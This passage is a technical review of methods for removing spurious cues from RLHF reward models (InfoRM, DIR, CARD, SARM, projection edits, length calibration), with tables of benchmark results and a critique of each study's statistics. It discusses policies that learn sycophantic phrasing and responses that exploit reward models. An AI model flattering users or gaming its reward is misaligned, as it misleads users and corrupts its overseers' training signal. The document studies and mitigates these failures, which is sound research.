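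Like equal average scores, independence is the wrong target if the cue accompanies better answers. In Wang and colleagues' sycophancy data, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opens the chosen response in 80 percent of pairs and the rejected one in the rest. A perfect model that gave every chosen response 1 and every rejected one 0 would average 0.8 on responses with the phrase and 0.2 on those without. The penalty would push this model to deduct up to 0.6 points for the phrase. A second, conditional version avoids this by applying the penalty separately within the chosen and the rejected responses.

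Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B policies with PPO and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase on 92.7 percent of prompts. This fell to 62.6 percent with the unconditional penalty and 19.8 percent with the conditional one.

That drop may exaggerate the change in behavior, because a prompt counts only if every response to it contains the phrase. A policy that used the phrase in 97 percent of its responses to every prompt would score about 20 percent on this measure. The prompt template also has the user suggest the correct answer, so the test measures a verbal habit, not agreement with users who are wrong.

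In another test, the policies classified reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which every positive review mentioned the same topic, such as food. The table shows averages over three topics per dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the topic, and bias is how strongly the policy favors one label when the topic appears.

| Reviews | Ordinary: accuracy / bias | Unconditional: accuracy / bias | Conditional: accuracy / bias |
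|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1 / 13.9 | 97.7 / 3.8 | 98.6 / 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9 / 18.2 | 88.0 / 11.7 | 57.6 / 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0 / 9.9 | 65.3 / 2.3 | 82.4 / 1.8 |

The conditional penalty reduced bias most on all three datasets, but it lowered accuracy by 16 points on the film reviews, and neither version is safe to use without checking.

Wang and colleagues also tested the conditional and unconditional penalties on length and demographic discrimination. For length, both generally produced policies with higher win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. For discrimination, they sorted responses into 60 demographic bins, and the average effect of race, gender and age on the policy's decisions fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and to 0.058 with the unconditional one.

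### Limiting what the representation carries

The independence penalty requires a measurement of the cue for every response. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to do without one by limiting how much information of any kind reaches the score. Their reward model turns each response x into a short random code s, with a mean and a spread that the network computes, and a small network g scores the code. Training minimizes

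−log σ(g(s_chosen) − g(s_rejected)) + β Σ KL(p(s | x) ‖ N(0, I)),

where the sum covers the two responses and N(0, I) is standard normal noise. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty on a policy.) A coordinate that is pure noise for every response costs nothing. If its spread is 1 and its mean is 2, it costs 2²/2 = 2 units of information. The model should therefore keep only information that helps enough in predicting people's choices.

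This loss removes accidental details better than systematic biases, because a cue that annotators favor helps predict their choices enough to outweigh the penalty for keeping it. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that nothing in InfoRM's loss refers to the cue.

InfoRM still produced better policies than a standard reward model. In a simulation with a gold reward model, the gold score eventually fell when PPO used the standard reward model but kept rising with InfoRM, even after Miao and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels. They then trained 7-billion-parameter policies on human preferences and had GPT-4 compare the answers. On helpfulness prompts, the InfoRM policy won 54.5 percent of comparisons with the standard policy and lost 12.0 percent. When the standard policy was trained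 with a KL penalty, the InfoRM policy won 49.0 percent and lost 19.5 percent.

Some of the same researchers later repeated the comparison with four base models in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025). The table shows InfoRM's win and loss percentages against a standard reward model with a KL penalty.

| Base model | Helpfulness prompts: win / lose | Harmlessness prompts: win / lose |
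|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 |

InfoRM alone lost on harmlessness with two of the four models. Its policy lacked a restraint that the standard policy had, so Miao and colleagues added one based on the code. They lower the reward by γ times the distance between a response's code and the average code of the starting model's responses, measured relative to the usual spread in each direction. Responses that GPT-4 had flagged as exploiting the reward model tended to lie far from that average. With this penalty, the Qwen2.5 policy won 33.9 percent of the harmlessness comparisons and lost 27.1 percent. These comparisons measure overall quality, so they don't show which cues InfoRM removes.

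### Penalizing information about one cue

Li and colleagues penalize only information about a named cue. Their method, DIR, labels each training pair with b, for example whether the chosen response is the longer one. A small classifier q tries to predict b from Δh, the difference between the two responses' last hidden states. The reward model then minimizes

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ · averageᵢ [log q(bᵢ | Δhᵢ) − averageⱼ log q(bⱼ | Δhᵢ)].

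The bracket compares how well the classifier predicts a pair's own label with how well the same prediction fits labels from the whole batch. If the two labels are equally common, a classifier that gives the right label 90 percent probability makes the bracket ½(log 0.9 − log 0.1), or about 1.1, while one that only guesses makes it zero. The paper's printed equation has the opposite sign, which would reward keeping the information. The classifier and the reward model train in alternation, so the classifier keeps learning to detect whatever trace of the cue remains. Unlike a projection, this can remove nonlinear traces, but only those the classifier can detect.

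For length, Li and colleagues trained a reward model on 80,000 Skywork pairs. Its scores correlated with length at 0.468 on RM-Bench, compared with 0.533 after ordinary training. They then used several reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO. The table gives average accuracy over nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and win rates against a version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The last column adjusts the win rate for response length.

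| Reward model used for PPO | Nine tests (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Length-adjusted win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 62.8 | – | – |
| Skywork | 63.3 | 29.4 | 13.2 |
| Shen and colleagues' length correction | 63.1 | 26.6 | 11.4 |
| InfoRM | 62.8 | 25.2 | 11.0 |
| DIR | 66.2 | 31.3 | 19.7 |

The gain in length-adjusted win rate is the most convincing result because it suggests that the policy improved in ways other than length. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, the DIR policy also beat the starting policy 54.3 percent of the time while shortening its average response from 754 to 679 tokens.

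Most of the gain on the nine tests comes from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6 to 55.9 percent. Three other reward models, including Skywork, also raised TriviaQA accuracy, to between 48 and 52 percent. On the remaining eight tests, DIR improved on the starting policy by only 0.9 points on average, though it beat the Skywork policy by 2.4.

Raising λ from 1 to 10 produced the same kind of trade-off as many post-hoc edits. RM-Bench Hard accuracy rose from 47.9 to 64.4 percent, while Easy fell from 88.9 to 74.9 and Normal fell from 73.6 to 71.3. The average of the three splits rose only from 70.1 to 70.2. Li and colleagues report an overall improvement of 0.8 points, but the two totals appear to use different averages, one over subjects and the other over splits. They chose λ = 1 because accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, dropped at higher values.

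They tested sycophancy and formatting on the reward model alone. For sycophancy, they inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right." into 40 percent of the training examples, mostly in the chosen response, and added it to the worse answers in a test set. Accuracy on the altered test pairs was 82.6 percent with ordinary training, 87.2 percent with InfoRM and 88.6 percent with DIR. InfoRM achieved about three-quarters of DIR's improvement without any labels for the phrase. As in similar tests of post-hoc edits, a model that penalized the phrase would also do well on this test.

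To test DIR on formatting, the researchers added a small number of pairs that wrongly favored bold text or lists. DIR reduced how often the model preferred bold text from 89.0 to 51.2 percent, close to the ideal of 50. Accuracy fell by 5.3 points on one of four groups of RewardBench questions and rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points on the others. However, leaving out the biased pairs, about 2 percent of the data, lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 7.6 points on all four groups. Removing so little data should barely affect accuracy, so differences of this size may partly reflect variation between training runs.

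DIR can also target two cues at once by adding a classifier and a penalty for each. With penalties for both length and sycophancy, accuracy on the altered sycophancy pairs was 84.4 percent, compared with 88.6 percent with the sycophancy penalty alone. Most of the gain on sycophancy disappeared, although the length correlation still fell.

### Recovering separate latent variables

A third approach splits the representation in two and lets only one part determine the score. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that hidden factors generate each text T. Some of these, Z_S, depend on the cue S, and the rest, Z_C, are independent of it. Their method, CARD, trains an encoder to infer both sets and a decoder to rebuild the text from them, by minimizing

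−log p(T | Z) + β · KL(q(Z | T) ‖ p(Z | S)) + λ · HSIC(Z_C, S).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second keeps the inferred factors close to the distribution expected for that value of the cue. The third, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), measures statistical dependence and pushes information about the cue out of Z_C. A separate reward model then learns from Z_C alone.

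The guarantee is that the data determine Z_C up to a reversible relabeling, a property called identifiability. It requires that the text determine the factors exactly. It also requires that the cue affect Z_S enough that every set of factor values whose definition involves Z_S has different probabilities under at least two values of the cue.

The method is proven to recover Z_C, but because of the entanglement problem, Z_C may not contain everything that matters for quality. If complete answers tend to be longer, completeness depends on length and belongs to Z_S by definition, so the reward model loses it.

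A second theorem covers cases where nobody has measured the cue. It uses scores from several annotators, assumes that each annotator's reward is a linear function of some of the factors, and recovers the factors they all share. These are the non-spurious factors only if every annotator uses all the non-spurious factors and no spurious factor influences every annotator. A widespread preference for long or confident answers would break the second condition, and a reward model is most likely to learn preferences that are widespread.

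Ng and colleagues tested only known cues, used small models (BERT as the encoder and GPT-2 in the decoder), and did not train a policy. In simulated data, the recovered and true factors predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83. On text, they varied how strongly the cue correlated with the right answer and reported each method's lowest accuracy.

| Reward model | Sycophantic phrase | Review topic |
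|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Independence penalty (Wang and colleagues) | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |

CARD is the most robust, but 0.60 is not far above guessing. On the review task, accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.55 when the reward model used both sets of factors, and to 0.53 when it used only the spurious set, so most of the gain came from the new representation as a whole rather than from the separation. Separation did reduce bias, which averaged 0.15 with Z_C alone and 0.42 with both sets.

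### A reward head that reads sparse features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, make cues easier to remove later instead of keeping them out. Their model, SARM, computes its score directly from SAE features:

r = Σ zᵢwᵢ,

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i at the last token and wᵢ its weight. They first train an SAE at the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using the last token of each sentence so that features capture more than single words. They then discard the later layers, freeze the SAE's encoder, and train the earlier layers and the weights on preference pairs with the usual loss. In the larger version, each score is a sum of at most 192 active features out of 65,536.

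If a feature has an activation of 3, lowering its weight from 0.5 to 0 takes 1.5 points off the score. Responses that don't activate the feature keep the same score. SteerRM may change those scores too, because it passes on an imperfect reconstruction of the hidden state. SARM avoids this because it never decodes the features.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by finding the feature most associated with safe answers in RM-Bench and multiplying its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, scores for the right answers to safety questions shifted upward, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. But that distribution combines wrong answers to safety questions with all answers on other subjects, so it might not show a rise in scores for unsafe answers. The experiment also strengthened a desirable feature, and didn't test whether lowering a weight removes a bias toward length or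 flattery.

Removing a bias this way requires a feature that represents the cue and little else. GPT-4o labeled one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations", but the texts that activate it include the stock closing "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Lowering its weight would reduce the reward for both polite padding and ethical advice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SAE training doesn't guarantee features that match the concepts a developer wants to control.

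The design does not seem to reduce preference accuracy. The larger SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model trained on the same preference data. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features help. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy with SARM.

### Labels, compute and reuse

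The independence penalty and DIR need a cue label for every response or pair they apply to, while a post-hoc edit may need only a few hundred contrast pairs. A program can label length. In the sycophancy experiments, researchers had inserted the phrase themselves, so they knew where it was. In ordinary preference data, they would need a reliable detector of flattery. InfoRM needs no cue labels, but developers can't choose which cues it removes.

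The extra computation is modest for a developer who is already training a reward model. On eight GPUs, ordinary training took Li and colleagues 50 minutes, DIR took 67 and InfoRM took 75. SARM took 40 GPU-hours for the SAE and another 40, on faster GPUs, for the reward model. Someone who has only a finished reward model would have to add the whole training run, which may be impossible if the model's preference data are private.

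Training has the advantage of letting the rest of the network adapt. When a penalty makes length less useful, the model can learn to rely on other evidence of quality, whereas a projection can use only what is already in the hidden state. This may explain some of DIR's policy gains, but none of these studies compares its method with an internal edit to a finished model.

Post-hoc edits are easier to revise than changes made during training. A developer can try five values of α in a projection without retraining, but needs five training runs to try five values of λ in DIR. SARM needs only one special training run, after which a developer can change the weight of any feature and restore it later.

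## What the edits cost in preference accuracy

Editing a finished reward model can't add new information to it. At best, the edit stops a cue from overriding an otherwise sound judgment, and at worst it removes some of the information behind that judgment. Either can lower accuracy on some pairs, so a drop alone isn't evidence of damage.

### Telling a lost shortcut from a lost ability

Suppose a benchmark has 300 pairs of answers. The cue favors the right answer in 100 pairs, appears equally in both answers in another 100, and favors the wrong answer in the last 100. The table shows the percentage of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly before and after two hypothetical edits.

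| | Cue favors right answer | Cue is equal | Cue favors wrong answer | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 75 | 45 | 70 |
| Edit A | 80 | 75 | 55 | 70 |
| Edit B | 80 | 65 | 65 | 70 |

Edit A raises accuracy by ten points on pairs where the cue favors the wrong answer and lowers it by ten on pairs where the cue favors the right one. Edit B produces the same average accuracy, but it makes the model worse at judging content, and a larger gain on the misleading pairs offsets that loss. The difference between the edits shows only on pairs where both answers have the cue equally, because there the cue can't favor either answer.

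Unchanged average accuracy after an edit can be a mild warning that the reward model lost some ability. Suppose the right answer's lead over the wrong one is normally distributed with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cue adds or subtracts another 0.7. Accuracy is then 92 percent when the cue favors the right answer, 76 percent when it favors neither, and 50 percent when it favors the wrong one. An edit that removes only the cue makes accuracy 76 percent in all three groups, a gain of 26 points where the cue was misleading and a loss of 16 where it was helpful. The gain is larger because more of the misleading pairs have leads near zero. A reward model that kept all its ability should therefore improve a little on average.

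SteerRM's matched pairs are RM-Bench's Normal split, where accuracy fell by one point on average. Fein and colleagues also have pairs matched for length, with incorrect solutions averaging 184 words and concise correct ones 171. Accuracy on these pairs changed by less than a point in the four newer models.

For hedging, the matched comparison is between a direct right answer and a direct wrong one. Its accuracy is the sum of two figures that Fein and colleagues report, the accuracy on hedged right answers and the penalty for hedging. After the edit, this accuracy went from 58.7 to 58.0 percent in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, from 76.2 to 76.0 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, from 74.7 to 75.0 in AllenAI-Llama-8B, and from 72.8 to 73.0 in Skywork-Llama-8B. This is good evidence that the edit removed a shortcut and little else, at least on questions like those used to find the direction.

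Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses, including matched pairs, can distinguish a successful correction from one that makes the trained policy worse or pushes it towards another cue. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in the set.

### RewardBench 2 before and after the edits

Fein and colleagues ran the edited models on RewardBench 2 to check whether the edits lowered accuracy outside their own question sets. The "combined" edit removes the directions for length, position, hedging and stated confidence together. The table gives each model's accuracy without an edit, then the change in percentage points after each edit.

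| Reward model | No edit (%) | Length | Position | Hedging | Confidence | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4 | −2.2 | −2.1 | −2.2 | −2.3 | −0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8 | −0.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −1.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8 | −1.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

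The reported mean preference accuracy is 70.1 percent without an edit and between 69.3 and 70.1 percent with one. Averaging the five models' accuracies gives slightly different means for two of the edits (69.6 instead of 69.3 for position, and 69.8 instead of 70.1 for hedging), which doesn't affect the conclusion.

The DeBERTa model starts so close to chance that it has little accuracy to lose, so the averages here cover only the other four models. The length edit lowers their accuracy by 0.7 points on average and the combined edit by 1.0, while the other three edits change the average by 0.2 points or less. The largest drop in any one model is 1.9 points, from the length edit in AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had the largest length penalty before editing.

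Fein and colleagues summarize these results with a non-inferiority test, which assumes that an edit lowered accuracy by at least some margin and checks whether the data rule this out. An ordinary significance test checks for any change in accuracy, and in a small study it can easily miss a real loss. With a margin of 5 percentage points, every edit passed the non-inferiority test in every model.

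They chose a margin of 5 points to match the spread among the five best models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The ten best span about 8 points. By this standard, an edit could move the best reward model down to about fifth place and still count as harmless. For Skywork-Llama-8B, a loss of 5 points would increase mistakes by about half, from 10.6 to 15.6 percent. A DeBERTa model that scored answers at random would lose only a point or two, well within the margin.

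The 5-point margin is too wide for anyone choosing between good reward models, though the measured losses are much smaller than that. A 2-point margin would be more informative, but the benchmark may be too small to test it. For the length edit in AllenAI-Llama-8B, the reported p-value is between 0.001 and 0.01, which implies a standard error of roughly 1.0 to 1.3 points. The true loss in accuracy could be anywhere from zero to about 4 points.

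The test was also easy for the hedging edit to pass. It changed the preferred answer in only 257 comparisons across the five models, less than 3 percent of the total, so it could hardly have lowered mean accuracy by 5 points even if every change had been for the worse. Because hedging rarely decides a comparison on RewardBench 2, a good result there is weak evidence of how the edit affects accuracy on prompts where hedging does decide.

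Malik and colleagues describe this kind of accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for successful training. Failing an accuracy test is therefore a bad sign for an edit, but passing one doesn't show that training with the edited reward model will succeed.

### Why the gap between right and wrong answers narrowed

Accuracy measures only whether right answers score higher than wrong ones. Fein and colleagues also measured the size of the gap by subtracting the average reward of the wrong answers on RewardBench 2 from the average reward of the right ones.

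| Reward model | No edit | Length | Position | Hedging | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.005 | −0.003 | −0.016 | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 3.65 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 3.03 | 2.95 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 10.68 | 10.07 | 6.94 | 7.64 | 5.52 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 2.81 | 2.49 | 2.76 | 2.95 | 2.54 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 20.22 | 19.84 | 11.86 | 5.23 | 5.00 |

(The combined edit in this table leaves out the confidence directions.)

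The gap narrowed in nearly every case, sometimes by a lot. Fein and colleagues observe that the edits mostly pulled extreme rewards towards the middle, which they take as a sign that spurious correlations had inflated some rewards and deflated others. Another possible explanation is that the edits removed information about quality.

The algebra of the projection gives some support to the second reading. When an edit removes a direction p, the average score gap between right and wrong answers shrinks by the head's weight on p times the average difference between those answers along p. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the hedging edit removed 15 of the gap's 20 points, so that direction had supplied about three-quarters of it. A cue unrelated to quality would be about equally common in right and wrong answers and would contribute very little to the gap. Right answers may be more direct on average, in which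 case directness was a helpful cue on this benchmark.

The position edit, which removes the position directions, is a clearer example. It cut Skywork-Llama-8B's gap by 41 percent, even though RewardBench 2 consists mostly of open-ended requests with no list of options. The directions therefore probably contribute something other than a bias towards option A on this benchmark.

If the edits removed so much useful signal, the rest of the hidden state apparently duplicates most of it, since accuracy stayed at 89 percent. The width of each confidence interval is proportional to how much the gap varies from prompt to prompt. The hedging edit reduced Skywork-Llama-8B's average gap to 26 percent of its former size and the variation to about 27 percent. Dividing every score by four would have had almost the same effect without changing any rankings. In all four newer models, no edit in the table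 lowered the gap by more than about a tenth relative to its variation.

So the edits seem to remove information about quality, but most of it is redundant for ranking. It may still matter for some kinds of prompts. Smaller reward gaps also affect training, because the size of the reward relative to the KL penalty matters there.

### When length should count

Researchers correct for length more often than for any other cue, but length also has the strongest case for sometimes affecting the reward. A user who asks for a 500-word summary should not get 50 words. Fein and colleagues therefore want length to make no difference when correctness is held fixed, rather than in every case. They can check this in math but not in an essay.

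Lamparth and colleagues' definition of a spurious feature helps explain why the essay is harder. A feature on their list of measured features is spurious if, among responses to the same prompt that match on all the other listed features, the average true reward doesn't depend on it. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on what else is on the list. Suppose the true reward depends only on how complete an answer is, and longer answers tend to be more complete. Length is spurious if the list includes completeness, but relevant if the list has only length and politeness, because length then helps predict completeness. In the second case, removing length also removes the model's indirect evidence of completeness, unless the hidden state represents completeness in some other way.

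The right weight on length also varies between prompts, but an edit to the reward head changes it by the same amount on all of them. For example, if 20 of 100 prompts call for a long answer, a reward model with a length bonus might make 2 mistakes on those 20 and 20 mistakes on the other 80. Removing the bonus might raise mistakes on the 20 prompts from 2 to 8 and reduce mistakes on the other 80 from 20 to 10. The drop in total mistakes from 22 to 18 would hide the fourfold increase on prompts that call for length.

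In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, which Fein and colleagues cite, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) observe that existing methods of separating length from quality often overcorrect and give poor results downstream. Their own method lets the weight on length depend on the context. An internal edit could do something similar only if the hidden state had a direction for being longer than the request calls for, separate from the direction for length itself. Finding that direction would require contrast pairs in which the same long answer is appropriate for one prompt and excessive for another.

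RM-Bench can't detect the problem, because correct answers in that benchmark are correct at any length. A better test would score prompts with explicit or implied length requirements separately from the rest. It would help to know how much of AllenAI-Llama-8B's 1.9-point loss after the length edit came from such prompts.

### Side effects compared

The table compares the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three kinds of test. Targeted tests contain the flaw the edit should correct. Untargeted tests come from the same source but either leave out that flaw or use answers matched on it, so an ideal edit would barely change accuracy on them.

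| Edit | Targeted test | Untargeted test | General test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length projection, Fein and colleagues | +10.1 (verbose solutions) | 0.0 (concise solutions) | −0.7 (RewardBench 2) |
| Hedging projection, Fein and colleagues | +25.4 (hedged right answers) | −0.1 (direct right answers) | +0.1 (RewardBench 2) |
| *HARVE* | +24.0 (target patterns) | +1.0 (other patterns) | Not measured |
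| SteerRM | +7.3 (RM-Bench Hard) | −1.0 (RM-Bench Normal) | Not measured |
| Feature Steering, *Preference Instability* | +41.7 (altered pairs) | −15.4 (unaltered pairs) | −6.8 (RewardBench 2) |
| Residual Correction, *Preference Instability* | +71.1 (altered pairs) | −3.9 (unaltered pairs) | +1.3 (RewardBench 2) |

The first two rows cover the four newer reward models. The last two rows start from 0 percent on altered pairs and 100 percent on unaltered ones by construction, so their gains look larger than they would on ordinary data.

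By these figures, the hedging projection has the best trade-off, with a large gain and no visible loss of accuracy. Feature Steering reduces accuracy the most, and almost all of its general accuracy loss is in two models. RewardBench 2 accuracy dropped from 87.0 to between 80.4 and 81.4 in Skywork-Llama-8B, and from 83.0 to between 57.9 and 59.8 in Skywork-Qwen-4B. The other two models started at 27.8 and 41.8, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

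Within each Skywork model, the loss in accuracy was nearly the same whichever alteration and dataset the researchers had used to choose the features, which suggests that the choice of features was not the main cause. Feature Steering replaces the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction. The researchers had trained their SAEs only on Anthropic HH, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, so the SAEs may reconstruct math solutions badly. Residual Correction uses the same SAEs but leaves the hidden state unchanged, and it never lowered the RewardBench 2 score by more than 0.8 points across all 18 combinations of model, dataset and alteration. A run with reconstruction but no suppressed features would show whether reconstruction caused the loss.

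Neither *HARVE* nor SteerRM includes a test like RewardBench 2. *HARVE*'s average on RM-Bench Hard can also hide losses in particular subjects. The edit raised GRM-Llama-3.2's overall accuracy by 3.6 points, but while chat accuracy rose from 31.8 to 64.3 percent, math accuracy fell from 36.2 to 28.9 percent.

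## Best-of-N selection with edited reward models

Accuracy on fixed pairs weights every comparison equally, but best-of-N depends almost entirely on the responses that the reward model scores highest. Suppose one response in a hundred has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above all the others. Only 2 percent of random pairs contain such a response, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 2 points. A set of 64 responses contains at least one flawed response 47 percent of the time, and best-of-N then selects a flawed response.

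Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general formula. Let u be a response's rank by score among everything the policy might write for a prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at that rank. The average quality of the selected response is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du.

With N = 1, every rank has the same weight, but with N = 64, about half the weight lies above the 99th percentile. An edit that improves most of the ranking but adds a few overrated responses at the top can therefore make selection worse.

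The formula uses only the ranks of responses within a prompt, so adding ten points to every score for one prompt or dividing all scores by four doesn't change which response wins.

Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt. Quality rarely fell as N grew, and every failure was in code generation. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an older experiment with 25 percent label noise, in which quality fell once N passed 16.

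### Pooled and within-prompt correlations

A common check for length bias is the correlation between score and length across responses to many prompts. This pooled correlation can be zero even if length decides every selection.

| Question | Lengths (hundreds of words) | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 8, 11 |
| Hard | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 4, 7 |

For each question, another 100 words adds 3 points, so the within-prompt correlation between length and score is 1 and best-of-N always selects the longest answer. Across all six answers, the correlation is zero because answers to the hard question are longer and score lower.

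Length and reward can also be correlated across prompts when length has no effect on selection. Suppose every answer to the simple question scores 4 and every answer to the hard one scores 7. The pooled correlation is 0.77, and the best-fit line through the six scores rises by 0.9 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line makes the pooled correlation zero but penalizes length by 0.9 points per 100 words within each prompt.

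Both examples follow from an identity:

pooled covariance = average within-prompt covariance + covariance between the prompts' average scores and average lengths.

If a correction makes the pooled covariance zero while the covariance between prompts is positive, the average within-prompt covariance has to be negative.

### Selecting after removing a length direction

Fein and colleagues tested their length projection with best-of-64 selection. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, wrote 64 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt. The researchers used the direction built from 293 of those prompts, not the one built from math problems, and tested it on the other 512.

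They then ran the same kind of test on GSM8K, computing directions from 512 questions and testing on 807. In both cases, the direction came from the same policy and collection of prompts as the test, so the results don't show how well a direction from a different policy or collection of prompts would work.

The table shows the average within-prompt correlation between score and length before and after the edit. The win rate estimates how often a judge would prefer the edited model's pick to the unedited model's if the two were equally long, so 50 percent means no change in quality.

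| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | GSM8K correlation | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 → +0.005 | 54.4 | +0.297 → −0.005 | 32.8 → 36.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 → +0.041 | 51.8 | −0.024 → −0.013 | 65.8 → 65.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 → +0.032 | 51.7 | −0.005 → −0.008 | 71.9 → 71.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2 | +0.030 → +0.001 | 71.5 → 71.3 |
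| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 → +0.087 | 51.5 | +0.022 → −0.007 | 68.3 → 68.5 |

On AlpacaEval, the mean absolute correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the win rate was above 50 percent for four of the five reward models. The gains for the three Skywork models were less than 2 points each.

Fein and colleagues report all four gains as significant at p < 0.001. For the smallest gain, that requires a standard error below half a point. If each of the 512 comparisons had a winner and a loser, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and chance could easily explain the Skywork gains. The reported error may be smaller because the two versions often picked the same response, or because it leaves out some of the uncertainty in the length adjustment.

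Removing the direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B made its selections worse, with a win rate of 46.2 percent against a parity of 50 percent. This was the only model that penalized length within AlpacaEval prompts, and the edit removed most of that penalty, as intended. A mild length penalty may be useful here because a 1-billion-parameter policy may ramble in its longest responses. The direction may also have mixed length with completeness.

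On GSM8K, the mean absolute correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and mean accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. The whole 0.7-point gain came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose by 3.6 points, or about 29 of the 807 questions. Accuracy in the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points, or about two questions. Fein and colleagues give no uncertainty for these accuracies. If the answers selected before and after the edit were independent, the standard error of DeBERTa's gain would be about 2.4 points. The error is smaller if the selections overlap, but the gain is still suggestive at best.

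The four newer models showed little length dependence on GSM8K before the edit, with a mean absolute correlation of 0.02, though they had penalized verbose rewrites of correct solutions. A policy's ordinary samples probably vary less in length than those rewrites did, so the penalty would have less effect on which sample is chosen.

Even a within-prompt correlation near zero can hide a bias, because it is averaged over prompts and opposite effects can cancel. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a related problem. After the researchers subtracted a length trend from a score, the corrected score still correlated with length at −0.26 among correct responses and +0.22 among incorrect ones.

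### Correcting scores with a pooled length curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct for length without access to the hidden states. They collect many scored responses, fit a smooth curve of score against length, and subtract it:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − f(length of y).

They estimate f by locally weighted regression, which fits a line around each length, giving the most weight to responses of similar length, so the curve can follow a length bonus that levels off or reverses. The method assumes that, on average, true quality does not depend on length, so it treats the whole trend as bias. It needs no quality labels, and calibrating 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

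In the original experiments, the calibration combined with a fixed length penalty raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. The calibration also improved at least one kind of selection within prompts. Huang and colleagues used calibrated scores to pick the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, then trained policies on those pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model during training. Length-controlled win rates were about 9.5 points higher for a Llama 3 policy and 7 points higher for a Gemma 2 policy than with pairs chosen by the uncalibrated scores.

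It did less well in the best-of-64 test. The figures below appear in both Fein and colleagues' paper and a longer analysis by Lamparth and colleagues, but the papers share authors and data, so neither independently confirms the other.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | GSM8K correlation | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 → +0.048 | 50.4 | +0.297 → +0.015 | 32.8 → 32.3 |
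| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2 | −0.024 → +0.074 | 65.8 → 66.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2 | −0.005 → +0.134 | 71.9 → 71.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7 | +0.030 → +0.146 | 71.5 → 67.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1 | +0.022 → +0.112 | 68.3 → 68.3 |

On AlpacaEval, the calibration reduced the mean absolute pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, as designed. But within prompts, all four leading models ended with negative correlations, and three of these were larger in absolute value than before. This resembles the second example above. Prompts with longer responses apparently also had higher scores, and the calibration turned that difference between prompts into a length penalty within each prompt.

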